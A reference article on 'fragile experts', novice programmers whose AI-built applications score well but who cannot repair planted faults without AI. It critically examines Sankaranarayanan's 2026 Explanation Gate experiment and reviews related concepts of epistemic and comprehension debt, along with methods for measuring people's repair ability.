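# Fragile experts: people who work well with AI but cannot repair the work when it fails

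## What is a fragile expert?

A fragile expert is a person who produces good work with an AI tool but is poor at finding and fixing faults in that work. The term comes from software and dates from February 2026. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) used it for novice programmers who had built a working application with an AI's help but mostly could not fix it once the AI was gone.

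The tools are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and computer code on request. Before them, a working program was decent evidence that its author understood programming, though never proof, since programmers have long copied code they only half understood. That evidence is weaker when a model writes the whole program. The term combines the old worry about deskilling, in which workers lose skills once a machine does the work, with a newer worry that people who train with AI from the start may never acquire those skills. Sankaranarayanan wrote about programmers, but the definition can also apply to an analyst with a spreadsheet or a lawyer with a contract.

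The definition has two parts. Functional performance is how well the finished work meets its requirements when the tool is available. Sankaranarayanan calls it functional utility and scored it by running twelve automatic checks on each application. Corrective competence is the ability to notice that work has failed, find the cause and repair it. In a fragile expert, Sankaranarayanan writes, high functional utility "masks critically low corrective competence". Good output hides the weakness from other people and quite possibly from the expert too.

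"Expert" here describes how the participants' output looked, not their skill. They were students and recent graduates of coding bootcamps who could write a loop and define a function but had no professional experience of React, the programming framework that the task required. Sankaranarayanan describes a comparable group of developers as "senior architects in capability but junior interns in comprehension", and concedes that the results may not apply to experienced programmers. Those programmers already have a mental model, an understanding of how such a system works that lets them predict and diagnose its behaviour.

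Sankaranarayanan treats corrective competence as a single ability. This reference splits it into noticing, diagnosing and repairing because people can fail at one step and manage the others. For example, a clinic's online booking page might occasionally give two patients the same appointment. Somebody first has to notice the problem, which is hard when the page looks normal and each patient receives a confirmation. Diagnosing it means finding that the page checks that a slot is free but saves the booking a moment later, so two people who click together both pass the check. Repairing it means making the check and the save one indivisible step without breaking anything else.

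An alarm or an angry patient can reveal a failure. In *Epistemological Debt*, a conceptual paper on software organisations, Ginac (2026) therefore expects monitoring systems to determine how quickly a firm detects a failure, and missing understanding to lengthen the diagnosis. Sankaranarayanan's participants knew the symptom before they started (courses vanished from a timetable when the user reloaded the page), so their results are evidence about diagnosis and repair but provide little evidence about noticing. Where there is no alarm, noticing a failure also takes knowledge. In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, Ahmad (2026) analysed 621 project diaries by 207 students at a Swedish university. Some students had accepted faulty AI code because they did not know enough to see the fault, which surfaced only when the program ran, and Ahmad concludes that verification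 is "a competence, not merely a behavior".

### Four combinations of performance and repair

Performance and repair ability can vary separately, which gives four combinations. The booking page serves as the example for each.

| | Strong at repair | Weak at repair |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | A developer has an AI write the page and asks about the parts she does not follow. When double bookings appear, she finds the cause and fixes it. | The fragile expert. He builds an equally good page from code he has not read. When double bookings appear, he rearranges the buttons and gets nowhere. |
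| Poor work | An old hand gets little out of the AI, works slowly and delivers a page with half the features missing. What there is, he can mend. | A beginner's page loses bookings, and she cannot tell why. |

The two people in the top row deliver the same page. A client or manager who sees only that page cannot tell them apart, because they differ in what they would do after a failure, and no failure has happened yet. For example, two of Sankaranarayanan's participants, both with unrestricted AI, produced applications that scored 95% and 98%, but only the one who scored 98% could later repair a planted fault.

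Other records a manager might consult are not much better. Ginac argues, without having run a study, that delivery speed typically rises when people hand their reasoning to an AI, while their seniority and authority to approve changes stay the same. Measuring how much someone uses AI does not help either. According to *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), learners can delegate heavily and still understand the result by checking, explaining and maintaining it, but even one component they don't understand can leave a serious gap if the system depends on it.

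A programmer may be able to repair one system but not another, so the grid is misleading when it makes repair ability look like a fixed trait. Ginac gives the example of a programmer with twenty years' experience who joined a codebase last month and has no more idea than a newcomer of why it works. This can happen even with one's own work. Willison (2026), an experienced developer, described prompting entire features into existence without reviewing them, and then "getting lost in my own projects". That is one man's account, but it suggests that the label should apply to a person's relation to a particular piece of work.

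The definition also concerns what the person can do without the AI. One practitioner quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) gives each bug to the AI to analyse and fix, then reruns the tests. A fragile expert can keep a system going this way for as long as the AI's repairs work. The weakness shows when a repair fails or the AI is unavailable. Better models presumably make failed repairs rarer.

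### Never learned, lost, or not applied

People can fail to repair an AI's work for very different reasons. One person may never have acquired the skill, like a trainee whose AI has written every database query since the first day. Another may have written such queries for years, then stopped and lost the skill through disuse, which is deskilling in the strict sense. A third may have the skill but be careless, like a competent programmer who approves a change without reading it. Psychologists would discuss that lapse under automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

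Ginac proposes testing for carelessness by telling the person to check the work. If they then find the fault, their attention had lapsed, and if they still cannot find it, they lack the knowledge. The test does not show whether they lost the skill or never acquired it, which requires a record of what they could do before. In Ginac's framework, experiments with programmers learning unfamiliar tools support the claim that understanding can fail to form, but the claim that it decays when programmers use it less is only an open hypothesis.

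Knowledge can also go out of date without decaying. Ginac imagines an engineer who designed the part of a payment service that retries failed payments. Over six months, AI-written changes rework it, and she approves each one. Customers then report duplicate charges. She first checks the safeguard she built against duplicates and finds it working as intended. But one of the changes gives every retry a new identifier, so the safeguard treats each retry as a new payment. Her skill is intact and she is paying attention, but her mental model describes a system that no longer exists. Ginac would identify such a case by comparing her diagnoses of code she worked out herself with her diagnoses of code that changed without her.

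Ginac writes about knowledge of one particular system. Sankaranarayanan's repair task required both that kind of knowledge and a general understanding of how programs wait for a server's reply, and a novice who lacked either could fail it.

The term "fragile expert" best fits people who never acquired a skill, which is probably the condition of Sankaranarayanan's novices. It also fits people who have lost a skill, because they too produce work they cannot repair. It should not include careless people, who can repair the work once they look at it. Sankaranarayanan blurs this distinction by citing a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group as corporate-scale evidence of the same dynamic. In that experiment, AI help lowered correctness by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability. The consultants were skilled but relied too heavily on the AI's answers, so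 their failure looks more like misplaced trust than missing skill.

### Vibe coding, offloading and outsourcing

Sankaranarayanan traces the problem to vibe coding, a phrase that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, reviewed 266 sources and found the phrase used in a loose and a strict sense. In the loose sense, a developer describes what they want, mainly in ordinary language, and a model writes and revises the code. In Karpathy's stricter sense, the developer also reads little or none of the code line by line, and accepts or rejects it by how the program behaves. The strict sense is the one that matters for fragile experts, because someone who judges a program by its behaviour learns that it works but may never learn why.

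Sankaranarayanan describes what a fragile expert hands over to AI using a distinction from the educational psychologist Paul Kirschner. In *Offloading?*, a blog post of January 2026, Kirschner objected to colleagues who had described AI as a tool for cognitive offloading. He wrote that pencil and paper are tools for offloading, because a person solving a maths problem can write down intermediate results instead of holding them in memory, and still does the thinking. People who ask an AI to write code or summarise an article hand over the thinking itself, which Kirschner calls cognitive outsourcing. He does not condemn outsourcing, which can save time on a routine email. But it also removes practice, and a capacity that people routinely outsource may weaken or never develop. The same AI can serve either purpose, depending on whether a writer asks it to criticise a draft or to write one.

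The line is harder to draw than the examples suggest. Kirschner lists calculators first among the tools that leave the thinking to the user and, a few paragraphs later, among those that take it over. Both are probably right, because whether a tool takes over incidental effort or reasoning depends on what the person is supposed to be doing or learning. Arithmetic is incidental for an engineer checking a beam, but it is the skill a child learning to multiply needs to practise. In programming, Sankaranarayanan says a tool may safely handle syntax but not logic, and adds that novices cannot yet tell the two apart. Not everyone uses Kirschner's terms as he does. Network for Quality Digital Education's *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education* (2026) classes outsourcing as the detrimental kind of offloading.

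### Epistemic debt and its rivals

Epistemic debt is the gap between what a piece of work does and what the person responsible for it understands. The metaphor comes from technical debt, the programmer Ward Cunningham's 1992 comparison of hurried code to a loan that someone must later repay with extra work. *Epistemic Debt* (Ionescu, Schlund and Schmidbauer, 2020) applied the idea to smart manufacturing, where factories run on complex software. It used the term for an organisation's long-term cost of redesigning, replacing or reconfiguring systems whose internals it does not understand or cannot know. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's related idea of "intellectual debt" applies to society at large. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) explains that people incur this debt when they adopt machine-made answers without knowing the causes behind them, and that medicine has long accepted a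 similar lack of understanding for some of its treatments.

Sankaranarayanan moved epistemic debt into "the mind of the developer", where it consists of working software that a person owns legally but not cognitively. The paper also gives it a formula:

*E*(*t*) = *U*(*t*) − *C*(*t*)

Here *E* is the debt at time *t*, *U* is the functional utility that the person and AI achieve together, and *C* is the corrective competence of the person alone. A person's debt can therefore grow when the AI's output improves, even if their understanding stays the same. This makes sense, because they are now responsible for more work that they cannot explain. The formula works less well as a measurement. Sankaranarayanan uses a group's average score on the software checks for *U* and the percentage of the group who managed a repair for *C*, and the difference between those two percentages has no clear unit.

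Three rival names are in use, and they are applied to different things. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) uses "cognitive debt" to mean that a person understands too little of a system for a specific task. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) uses it for a team whose shared understanding has eroded. Ahmad's study applies "comprehension debt" to a team, while the practitioners' writing reviewed in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an individual. Osmani (2026) measures comprehension debt across a whole system, as the code that no human understands, and treats the term as a synonym for cognitive debt. Ginac uses "epistemological debt" for the share of a system's behaviour that none of its maintainers can explain.

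A team can employ fragile experts and still carry little debt as a team because, as Tavantzis and colleagues point out, one developer's ignorance need not be a problem if a colleague has the missing knowledge. The student team that Storey describes had no such colleague. By the eighth week of their course, simple changes were breaking their product in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code until it became clear that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

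## What did the experiment that introduced the term find?

Sankaranarayanan recruited 78 novice programmers through Prolific and UserInterviews.com, which find participants for research, and divided them into three groups of 26. Each person had 90 minutes to build a course scheduler, a small web application in which students enrol in courses and see them on a timetable. The time limit imitated the coding tests that employers set for job applicants. Everyone then had 30 minutes, without AI, to repair a fault that Sankaranarayanan had planted in the code.

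The groups differed in the AI help they had while building. The manual group had none. The free group could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, as they liked inside Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The gated group had the same model and editor, but a plug-in called VibeCheck withheld the model's code until the user had explained it. Sankaranarayanan calls this restriction the Explanation Gate.

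A script ran the twelve checks of functional performance in a web browser, so a program could score well even if its owner had never read any of its code.

### How the Explanation Gate works

When a gated user tried to insert AI-written code, a window opened in which they had to explain why the code worked. A language model graded the answer on the SOLO taxonomy, a scale that the education researchers John Biggs and Kevin Collis devised to describe how well the parts of a learner's answer fit together. A weak answer names one relevant fact, or lists several without connecting them. The gate required a "relational" answer, which explains how the parts affect each other.

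Suppose the AI has written the code behind the scheduler's "Enrol" button. The explanation "It waits for the server's reply, so the timetable never shows a course that the server has refused" would presumably pass, because it gives the reason for updating the timetable only after the server replies. "This lets the student enrol" only repeats the request, and "It sends a message to the server and updates the timetable" only lists two steps.

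If the judging model rejected an answer, it gave Socratic feedback (questions and hints rather than the solution) and the user tried again. The 26 gated users reached the gate 172 times, an average of 6.6 times each, and needed 2.4 attempts on average to pass it. Sankaranarayanan reports that 62% of the rejected explanations were tautologies, which repeated the user's prompt or the names of variables without giving a cause.

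The gate took a median of 14.2 minutes of users' building time, and 72% of the gated group at first called it "annoying" or "an obstacle". One participant got past the gate mainly with low-grade, tautological explanations and still delivered an application that scored 82%, but then ran out of time on the repair. Sankaranarayanan suspects that such users were gaming the system.

### The planted fault

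When a student enrols in a course, the page in their browser sends a request to a server, which records the enrolment in a database and replies a moment later. In the working program, the keyword `await` makes the code pause until that reply arrives. The page then adds the course to the timetable if the server confirms the enrolment, or undoes the change if the server refuses, perhaps because the course is full.

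Sankaranarayanan removed `await` and the step that undoes a refused enrolment. The altered page sends the request and adds the course without waiting for the server's reply, and the course stays on the timetable even if the server refuses it. The timetable looks right until the student refreshes the page. The browser then loads the server's record, and any course that the server did not save disappears.

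The fault is hard to find because everything visible seems to work, with the button responding and the course appearing. According to the troubleshooting logs, free users spent their time on the visible components and neglected the code that communicates with the server. Sankaranarayanan calls this a "Visual Trap".

The repair required no new technique, because everyone in the two AI groups had already built an enrolment feature that passed the automatic checks. They only had to recognise and restore something their own program had done correctly shortly before. Sankaranarayanan chose this fault, reasoning that anyone who could not repair it had probably never understood that part of their program.

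### Performance, time and repairs

| | Manual group | Free group | Gated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the checks | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Requirements met in 90 minutes | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Average building time | 88.4 minutes | 48.2 minutes | 64.6 minutes |
| Part of that time spent thinking about code | 88.4 minutes | 18.5 minutes | 36.3 minutes |
| People who repaired the fault | 18 of 26 (69%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |
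| 95% interval for the repair rate | 50 to 84% | 11 to 42% | 43 to 78% |

Both AI groups built much better applications than the manual group, and in less time. People who used the gate took about 16 minutes longer than free users, and the three-point difference between the two groups' scores could easily be chance. Free users had the highest-scoring applications but were by far the worst at repairing them, and 20 of the 26 failed to do so.

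Sankaranarayanan calls this a "collapse of competence", although these novices had little skill in React to lose.

### Consultants and contractors

The six free users who repaired the fault had sent an average of 4.2 prompts asking for an explanation, against 0.4 among the twenty who failed. Sankaranarayanan names these two styles of use after the AI's role. Some users treated it as a contractor, giving it orders such as "Make the button blue" and rarely scrolling through the code before clicking "Apply". Others treated it as a consultant and asked why it had written the code as it had.

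Sankaranarayanan concludes that consultants voluntarily do what the gate forces everyone else to do. A similar pattern appears in an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, which the revised version of the paper cites. The pattern fits the idea that explanation builds repair ability, but the comparison rests on six people who chose how to prompt, and they may have been more curious or better prepared from the start. One of the consultant prompts that Sankaranarayanan quotes asks why the AI used "a useEffect", which is a feature of React. A user has to read the code and know enough to pick out that feature before asking about it, and the same knowledge would help with the repair.

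The gated group provides better evidence of cause and effect because the experimenter, not the participant, decided who had to explain.

### How precise are the repair rates?

Each group had only 26 people, so the repair rates are uncertain. A 95% interval gives the range of true repair rates that fit the observed count reasonably well, and each interval in the table spans more than 30 percentage points. Even so, the free group's interval does not overlap with either of the others. It ends at 42%, while the gated group's begins at 43% and the manual group's at 50%.

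Gated and free users differ by 38 percentage points, but the data are consistent with a true gap of anywhere from about 12 to 59. This is good evidence of a difference, though its size is uncertain. The results of the manual and gated groups differ by only two people, so the gate could leave people anywhere from 31 points worse at repair than manual coding to 17 points better. The experiment therefore cannot show that gated users repair as well as people who wrote the code themselves.

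Sankaranarayanan compared the three groups with a chi-square test, which measures how far their counts depart from what equally able groups would produce. The paper reports a chi-square of 13.8, but the published counts give about 12.7. Correcting this arithmetical slip raises the probability of counts this uneven arising by chance from 0.001 to a little under 0.002, which does not change the conclusion.

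Two free users received performance scores of 95% and 98%. Twelve equally weighted pass-or-fail checks cannot produce those scores, because passing 11 gives 92% and passing all 12 gives 100%, so the scoring must have involved unequal weights or partial credit.

### Did the gate coach its users for the test?

To pass the gate, users had to answer questions about state updates. "State" is the information that a page currently holds, such as the list of enrolled courses. The planted fault removes the keyword `await`, so the page updates that list too early. One sample answer that the paper presents as good enough to pass even names `await`. Sankaranarayanan writes that gated users succeeded because they were "forced to explain this exact lifecycle" while building. This is also a reason to doubt the comparison, since only the gated users had rehearsed the topic of the test.

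The survey afterwards is consistent with this result. Among gated users who fixed the fault, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. Their answers don't show whether explaining the code gave them a mental model of the program, as the gate is meant to do, or the gate only drew their attention to the few lines that later broke.

Even a little coaching from the gate's questions could weaken the result. If four of the sixteen successful gated users made the repair only because the questions happened to cover the fault, the comparison would become twelve against six, a difference that chance could plausibly produce. A better experiment would plant one fault in code that the questions covered and another in code that they didn't. Gated users who had only rehearsed an answer would find only the first fault.

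Time is another possible explanation. Gated users spent 36.3 minutes thinking about code, about twice as long as free users. Sankaranarayanan counts writing code by hand, reading it and answering the gate as thinking. Across the three groups, the repair rate rises with this time. Perhaps looking at the code for another quarter of an hour, for any reason, would have helped as much as explaining it. Free users had more than 40 of their 90 minutes left, so the experiment could have tested this with another group that spent some of that time just reading the AI's code.

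It is also unclear whether the Socratic feedback contributed anything. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026) compared AI teaching assistants that gave programming students direct help with others that guided them by Socratic questioning. Students who received direct help were more likely to find a bug in which a program reads past the end of a list and explain a correct fix. The result is only descriptive, and the students were asking for help rather than defending an explanation, so it does not contradict Sankaranarayanan. But it gives some reason to think that if the gate works, it works because users have to explain the code, regardless of the style of feedback that follows.

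### What was the manual group repairing?

The manual group shows how hard the fault is to repair for a novice who has not used AI. Without that comparison, 6 repairs out of 26 might only mean that the task was difficult. However, the manual group had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out. Sankaranarayanan states that everyone in the two AI groups had a working enrolment feature before the fault was introduced, but does not say the same of the manual group, so some of its members may have had no enrolment code for the fault to affect.

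If these participants repaired their own unfinished applications, they probably had less code to search and had just written all of it, which would make the task easier for them than for a free user with a complete application. If they instead received a ready-made application, their 69% success rate is more impressive, because they were repairing a stranger's code. But it could not reflect the "high cognitive ownership" with which Sankaranarayanan explains it. This second case is a real possibility, because the study's public materials include a prepared version of the scheduler with the fault already in it.

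The manual group had a further advantage in either case. Its members had just spent nearly an hour and a half programming React without help, and they continued to work that way in the repair task. Free users had to switch to working without the AI, which they had not practised that day. The switch alone cannot explain their failures, since gated users also lost the AI and most of them succeeded.

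Free users did much worse than both the gated group and the manual group. Coaching could have inflated the gated group's repair rate, and an easier or smaller application could have helped the manual group, but neither problem affects both comparisons. It is therefore more likely than not that free use of the AI left novices less able to repair this fault, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. The evidence for the gate as a remedy is weaker because it depends entirely on the comparison between free and gated users, which coaching may have distorted.

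### Missing explanations and the author's caveats

According to the revised version of the paper, the plug-in did not store the text of the explanations that gated users typed. That text would help to settle the coaching question, because a reader could count how many explanations mentioned waiting for the server and see whether those users were the ones who found the fault. Yet the same version classifies 62% of the rejected explanations as tautologies. The judging model may have recorded a label for each explanation as it came in, which would account for the figure, but nobody could now check the labels or the passing grades against what people wrote.

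Sankaranarayanan acknowledges several limits. Gated users could have been more persistent because people may try harder when they know researchers are watching (the Hawthorne effect). To reduce this risk, the plug-in presented the judge's feedback as ordinary code editor warnings. The gate might also annoy experienced programmers without helping them. The revised paper adds that participants did only one task in one session of about two hours, whereas a professional's ignorance of a system builds up over months. The repair test also came right after the building task, so the experiment did not show whether what gated users learned would last.

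Critics might also object that fixing a bug measures debugging skill rather than understanding of the program. Sankaranarayanan replies that the fault was in code the participant had recently accepted. That answer is reasonable for the two AI groups, but it applies to the manual group only if its members were also repairing their own applications.

The paper's larger claims go well beyond these results. Sankaranarayanan warns of an "industry-wide collapse of competence" and treats an incident from early 2026 as confirmation. Thousands of developers had set up personal AI agents, called Clawdbot and later Moltbot, with generated configurations that left insecure connections open to attackers. The incident is a good example of people running software they did not understand, but no one tested whether they could repair the fault or compared them with developers who had configured their agents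 by hand.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

The experiment appears to have no published replication. *Knowledge Markers* (Mayr, 2026), a proposal for designing programming courses, repeats the three repair counts but does not retest them. Oertel and colleagues studied a related question with a different design, planting errors in code that participants had written themselves, produced with an AI or never seen before. The original paper's header names the 2026 meeting of Learning at Scale, a conference on educational technology, but the paper is not on the conference's *Full Research Papers* page, which also lists that year's works in progress and demonstrations.

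Sankaranarayanan published the plug-in, the starting code, a model solution, the twelve checks, the faulty version and the protocol, which makes the experiment easier to replicate. Sankaranarayanan chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its lead on coding benchmarks in autumn 2025, but according to Anthropic's *model deprecations* page, the company had announced the model's retirement that August and withdrew it on 22 October. Anyone repeating the study will probably have to use a newer model, so a different result could come from the model rather than from a flaw in the original experiment.

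## How can the ability to repair work be measured?

Researchers have at least six ways to test how well people deal with faults. Most of these tests cover only some of the steps from noticing a failure to repairing it, so two studies that both report on "understanding" may have measured quite different abilities.

| Test | What people do | Notice | Diagnose | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal test | Carry on working after losing the AI | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |
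| Fault injection into their own work | Find and fix a fault that a researcher has planted | Only if nobody tells them the symptom | Yes | Yes |
| Error hunt | Mark planted errors, knowing that there are some | Partly | Partly | No |
| Questions about their own work | Explain what it does or predict the effect of a change | No | Indirectly | No |
| Wrong AI advice | Answer a question after seeing advice that may be wrong | Yes | Partly | Only if they also supply the right answer |
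| Real incidents | Respond to a failure at work | Yes, as time to detection | Yes, as time to diagnosis | If the records include it |

A withdrawal test measures what people can do after losing the AI, and the task need not contain a fault. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game scored in discs, and those with an AI assistant clearly outperformed a comparison group without one. In later rounds, nobody had the assistant, and its former users held only 0.25 more discs per game than the comparison group, a difference that chance could easily produce. Without the comparison group, the loss of their advantage might have been mistaken for a loss of skill, but they played about as well as people who had never had the AI.

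Scores after withdrawal can also depend on the work people bring to the test. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a small browser game. Some used a coding agent, an AI that edits the program's files directly, and the others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Everyone then had to add features to their own game with only the chatbot. The students who had used the agent did slightly better, but they started this second task with better code. When the researchers adjusted for this difference, the agent group did worse.

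Researchers can test repair directly by putting a fault into people's own work. Sankaranarayanan's version did not test whether participants would notice the fault, because they already knew the symptom. A researcher could test noticing, explaining and fixing by revealing the fault in stages. Participants would first get their program back with the fault in it and be asked to check it before release. Those who missed the fault would then be told the symptom, and those who still could not explain it would be told the cause and asked to fix it. The stage at which each person succeeded would show where they had been stuck.

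In an error hunt, people know that something is wrong but not where. Oertel and colleagues planted four or five errors in each short program, such as a number off by one or a reversed condition, and participants marked the errors they found but did not correct them. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in programs they wrote themselves, against 34% in programs they produced with the AI. Remembering the original code shows knowledge of the program, but it does not help people find a fault that was there from the start.

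Their main measure was the average number of seconds per error found, but if someone found no errors, the researchers used the total time that person had spent looking. Somebody who gave up after 40 seconds would therefore score the same as somebody who found an error every 40 seconds.

Writing questions about a program takes less work than planting faults in it, and a language model can now write the questions for each person's own program. Balepur and colleagues used one to ask students which elements their code contained, what a given piece was for and how the website would change if that piece changed. To check that the wording did not give the answers away, they gave twelve recall questions to two students who had not seen the code. These two students got 38% right, below the 50% the researchers expected from guessing.

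Students answered without their full code in front of them, whereas anyone repairing a program can read it. Questions about the effect of a change are probably closest to diagnosis, because finding a cause also means working out what effects it would have. Pure recall is less like diagnosis, but it may still be useful for tracking knowledge over time. Bergh (2026) tracked knowledge this way in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, testing students immediately after a coding task and again 48 hours later.

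Tests with wrong AI advice measure whether people catch an error when nothing else reveals it, but the score mixes skill with willingness to follow advice. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed answers from 1,621 people who either worked alone or saw advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Among those who saw advice, deference to the AI varied by up to nearly as much as judgement did. Someone who always accepts the advice will score 90% if the AI is right nine times in ten and 50% if it is right half the time, without knowing anything about the questions. Researchers therefore need to report results on right and wrong advice separately.

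### The debt formula

Sankaranarayanan calculates epistemic debt by subtracting corrective competence from functional performance. The debt was 69.3 points for the free group (92.4 − 23.1), 27.6 for the gated group (89.1 − 61.5), and −4.0 for the manual group (65.2 − 69.2).

Each subtraction mixes an average score with a share of people, and its result also depends on how hard the one planted fault was to repair. If the fault had been a misspelt label on a button and 24 of the 26 free users had corrected it, their debt would have been about 0.1 points instead of 69.3, although they would have understood their programs no better. A fault that nobody could repair would have given every group a debt equal to its test score.

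The time limit also affects the measured debt. One of the six successful free users needed 21 minutes and 10 seconds for the repair. If Sankaranarayanan had allowed 20 minutes instead of 30, that person would have failed and the group's debt would have risen by at least 3.8 points.

The formula also counts worse work as an improvement. Sankaranarayanan reports that the Explanation Gate reduced the debt by 41.7 points, but only 38.4 come from additional repairs. The other 3.3 come from the gated group's slightly lower-scoring applications.

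The manual group's negative debt has a similar explanation. Sankaranarayanan takes it as a sign that the comprehension people gain by building something themselves slightly more than makes up for their lower scores. But if the manual group had built applications as good as the free group's without repairing any more faults than it did, its debt would have been 23.2 points. Someone who builds nothing and can repair nothing has the same debt, zero, as someone who builds perfect applications and can repair any fault.

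A better version would plant several faults, each breaking one of the twelve checks, and score people by the share of broken checks they restore. Both numbers would then describe one person's results on the same checks. They would still depend on how hard the faults were, so they would be useful only for comparing people who faced the same faults. Even then, reporting performance and repair separately would be more informative than subtracting one from the other.

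### From groups to individuals

Group averages cannot show how many fragile experts there are, because they do not link each worker's performance score to that worker's repair score. In the invented example below, the repair score is the percentage of ten planted faults that each worker fixed without AI. A fragile expert is anyone who scores at least 80 on performance and below 50 on repair.

| Team | Worker | Performance | Repair | Fragile expert? |
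|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Ana | 95 | 20 | Yes |
| North | Ben | 90 | 40 | Yes |
| North | Cara | 70 | 60 | No |
| North | Dev | 65 | 80 | No |
| South | Eve | 95 | 80 | No |
| South | Finn | 90 | 60 | No |
| South | Gita | 70 | 40 | No |
| South | Hugo | 65 | 20 | No |

Both teams average 80 on performance and 50 on repair, so the formula gives each a debt of 30 points. But North has two fragile experts and South has none. South's weak repairers also produce weak work, so their manager has some warning.

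The number of fragile experts depends on the cut-offs. If the repair cut-off were 70 instead of 50, Finn would also count as a fragile expert, although his abilities would be the same. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) scored ten experienced developers on task performance and on how well they could explain their work, then split them at the median of each score. Two developers scored high on one measure and low on the other. One passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution, and the other passed few but explained it well.

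Splitting a group at the median is convenient, but it labels roughly half the people "weak", even if all of them are excellent engineers. An employer would do better to base the cut-off on the job, for example by deciding which faults a programmer on night duty must be able to fix alone.

Researchers also need to know what people could do before they used AI. In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen, 2021), a third of the students in an online course struggled to explain small programs they had just submitted. AI coding assistants were not yet widely available, so a similar result today would not show that AI was responsible. Researchers also cannot infer people's earlier ability from work produced with AI. Balepur and colleagues gave everyone a twelve-question programming quiz at the start. Among those who then used the agent, students with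 low scores submitted code as accurate as that of students with high scores, but the scores did predict how well they understood the code.

It is too late to take a baseline of repair ability for someone who has used AI for years. The best substitute is to compare them with similar people who have worked without it, though such people are presumably becoming harder to find.

Testing each person on one fault is enough to compare large groups but far from enough to classify an individual. Suppose a competent programmer can repair 70% of the faults that typically arise in her work. A test with one fault would wrongly classify her as weak 30% of the time. If the test had five equally difficult, unrelated faults and classified her as weak when she repaired fewer than half, the error rate would be 16%. With ten faults, it would be about 5%.

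Riedl and Weidmann faced this problem in their main dataset, in which 667 people answered questions alone and then with a language model. Most people answered only three questions alone, so the researchers made no claims about any individual's rank. They estimated a correlation of 0.34 between ability alone and ability with AI, and 0.64 among people who answered six questions alone. The estimates are uncertain enough to be compatible, but the difference is a reason for caution, because too short a test may exaggerate how often the two abilities diverge.

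### Ginac's prediction for organisations

Studies of organisations can use real failures instead of planted ones. Ginac predicts that organisations that rely heavily on AI will take longer to diagnose failures in parts of a system that none of their maintainers understands. Ginac also expects them to detect failures as quickly as other organisations do and to have no more defects in their software.

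Suppose two payment firms start charging some customers twice, and alarms alert each firm within five minutes. Engineers at the firm that still writes most of its own code find the cause in 40 minutes, while those at the firm that relies on AI take three hours. This would fit the prediction, but the second firm might simply have a more complicated system or have just lost its best engineer. Ginac would therefore match organisations on system complexity, how much their monitoring reveals, staff turnover, experience of earlier incidents and the severity of the failure.

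Ginac would also measure understanding directly, by asking maintainers to explain part of the system, predict the effect of a change and diagnose a planted fault, all without AI. This testing has to happen before the incident, because engineers who have just spent three hours tracing a failure will know that part of the system well. Differences in understanding should account for differences in diagnosis time. The prediction would fail if maintainers at the AI-reliant organisations understood their systems equally well, or if they understood less but diagnosed unfamiliar failures just as fast. It would also fail if the matched factors explained the whole difference.

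If nobody has tested the maintainers in advance, Ginac would accept a change history that shows who worked out the code. Ordinary histories are becoming less suitable for this because a programmer who submits a change usually appears as its author, even if a model wrote every line. *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) argues that AI code generation invalidates measures that infer knowledge from authorship. Researchers would therefore also need logs from the AI tools.

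The least convincing part of the prediction is that the defect rate would stay the same. People who do not understand code also overlook faults when they review it, as Ahmad's students did, so more defects would presumably reach customers. This part is almost irrelevant under Ginac's criteria, because a decline in performance on conventional measures, including the defect rate, would neither confirm nor refute the prediction.

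A more practical problem is that engineers at AI-reliant firms will probably use AI during the incident too. If the AI finds the cause quickly, the firm's diagnosis time will be short even if nobody there understands the system. Ginac presents the design as a sketch and has not run the study.

### Should the AI be on or off?

Only a test without AI can show whether someone is a fragile expert, because the definition concerns what the person can do alone. Such tests are becoming harder to run. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked experienced programmers to submit tasks from their own projects and then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

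METR was measuring speed, but the same behaviour would distort a test of repair. The people who depend most on AI may be the least willing to take part, and the test would then miss many of the people most likely to be fragile experts. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed task. Balepur and colleagues expected some students to break a complete ban on AI, so they allowed a limited chatbot instead. It could not see the student's code and gave at most five lines of generic code at a time. Students who had been using the agent had five minutes to get used to it.

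In *Framing, Judging, Steering*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) object on principle to testing people without AI. They argue that as models do more of the work, such tests cover a shrinking part of what competent work requires. This is a good reason to test people with AI as well, but a weaker reason to drop the unaided test, since someone still has to take over when the AI cannot repair a fault.

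A test that lets people use AI has to include faults that the AI cannot fix unaided, or it will mainly measure the AI. Oertel and colleagues used a suitable kind of task in their coding experiment, where the language model failed to produce a working grade calculator on its first attempt in all ten trials. Newer models might well succeed, so researchers would have to keep replacing such tasks.

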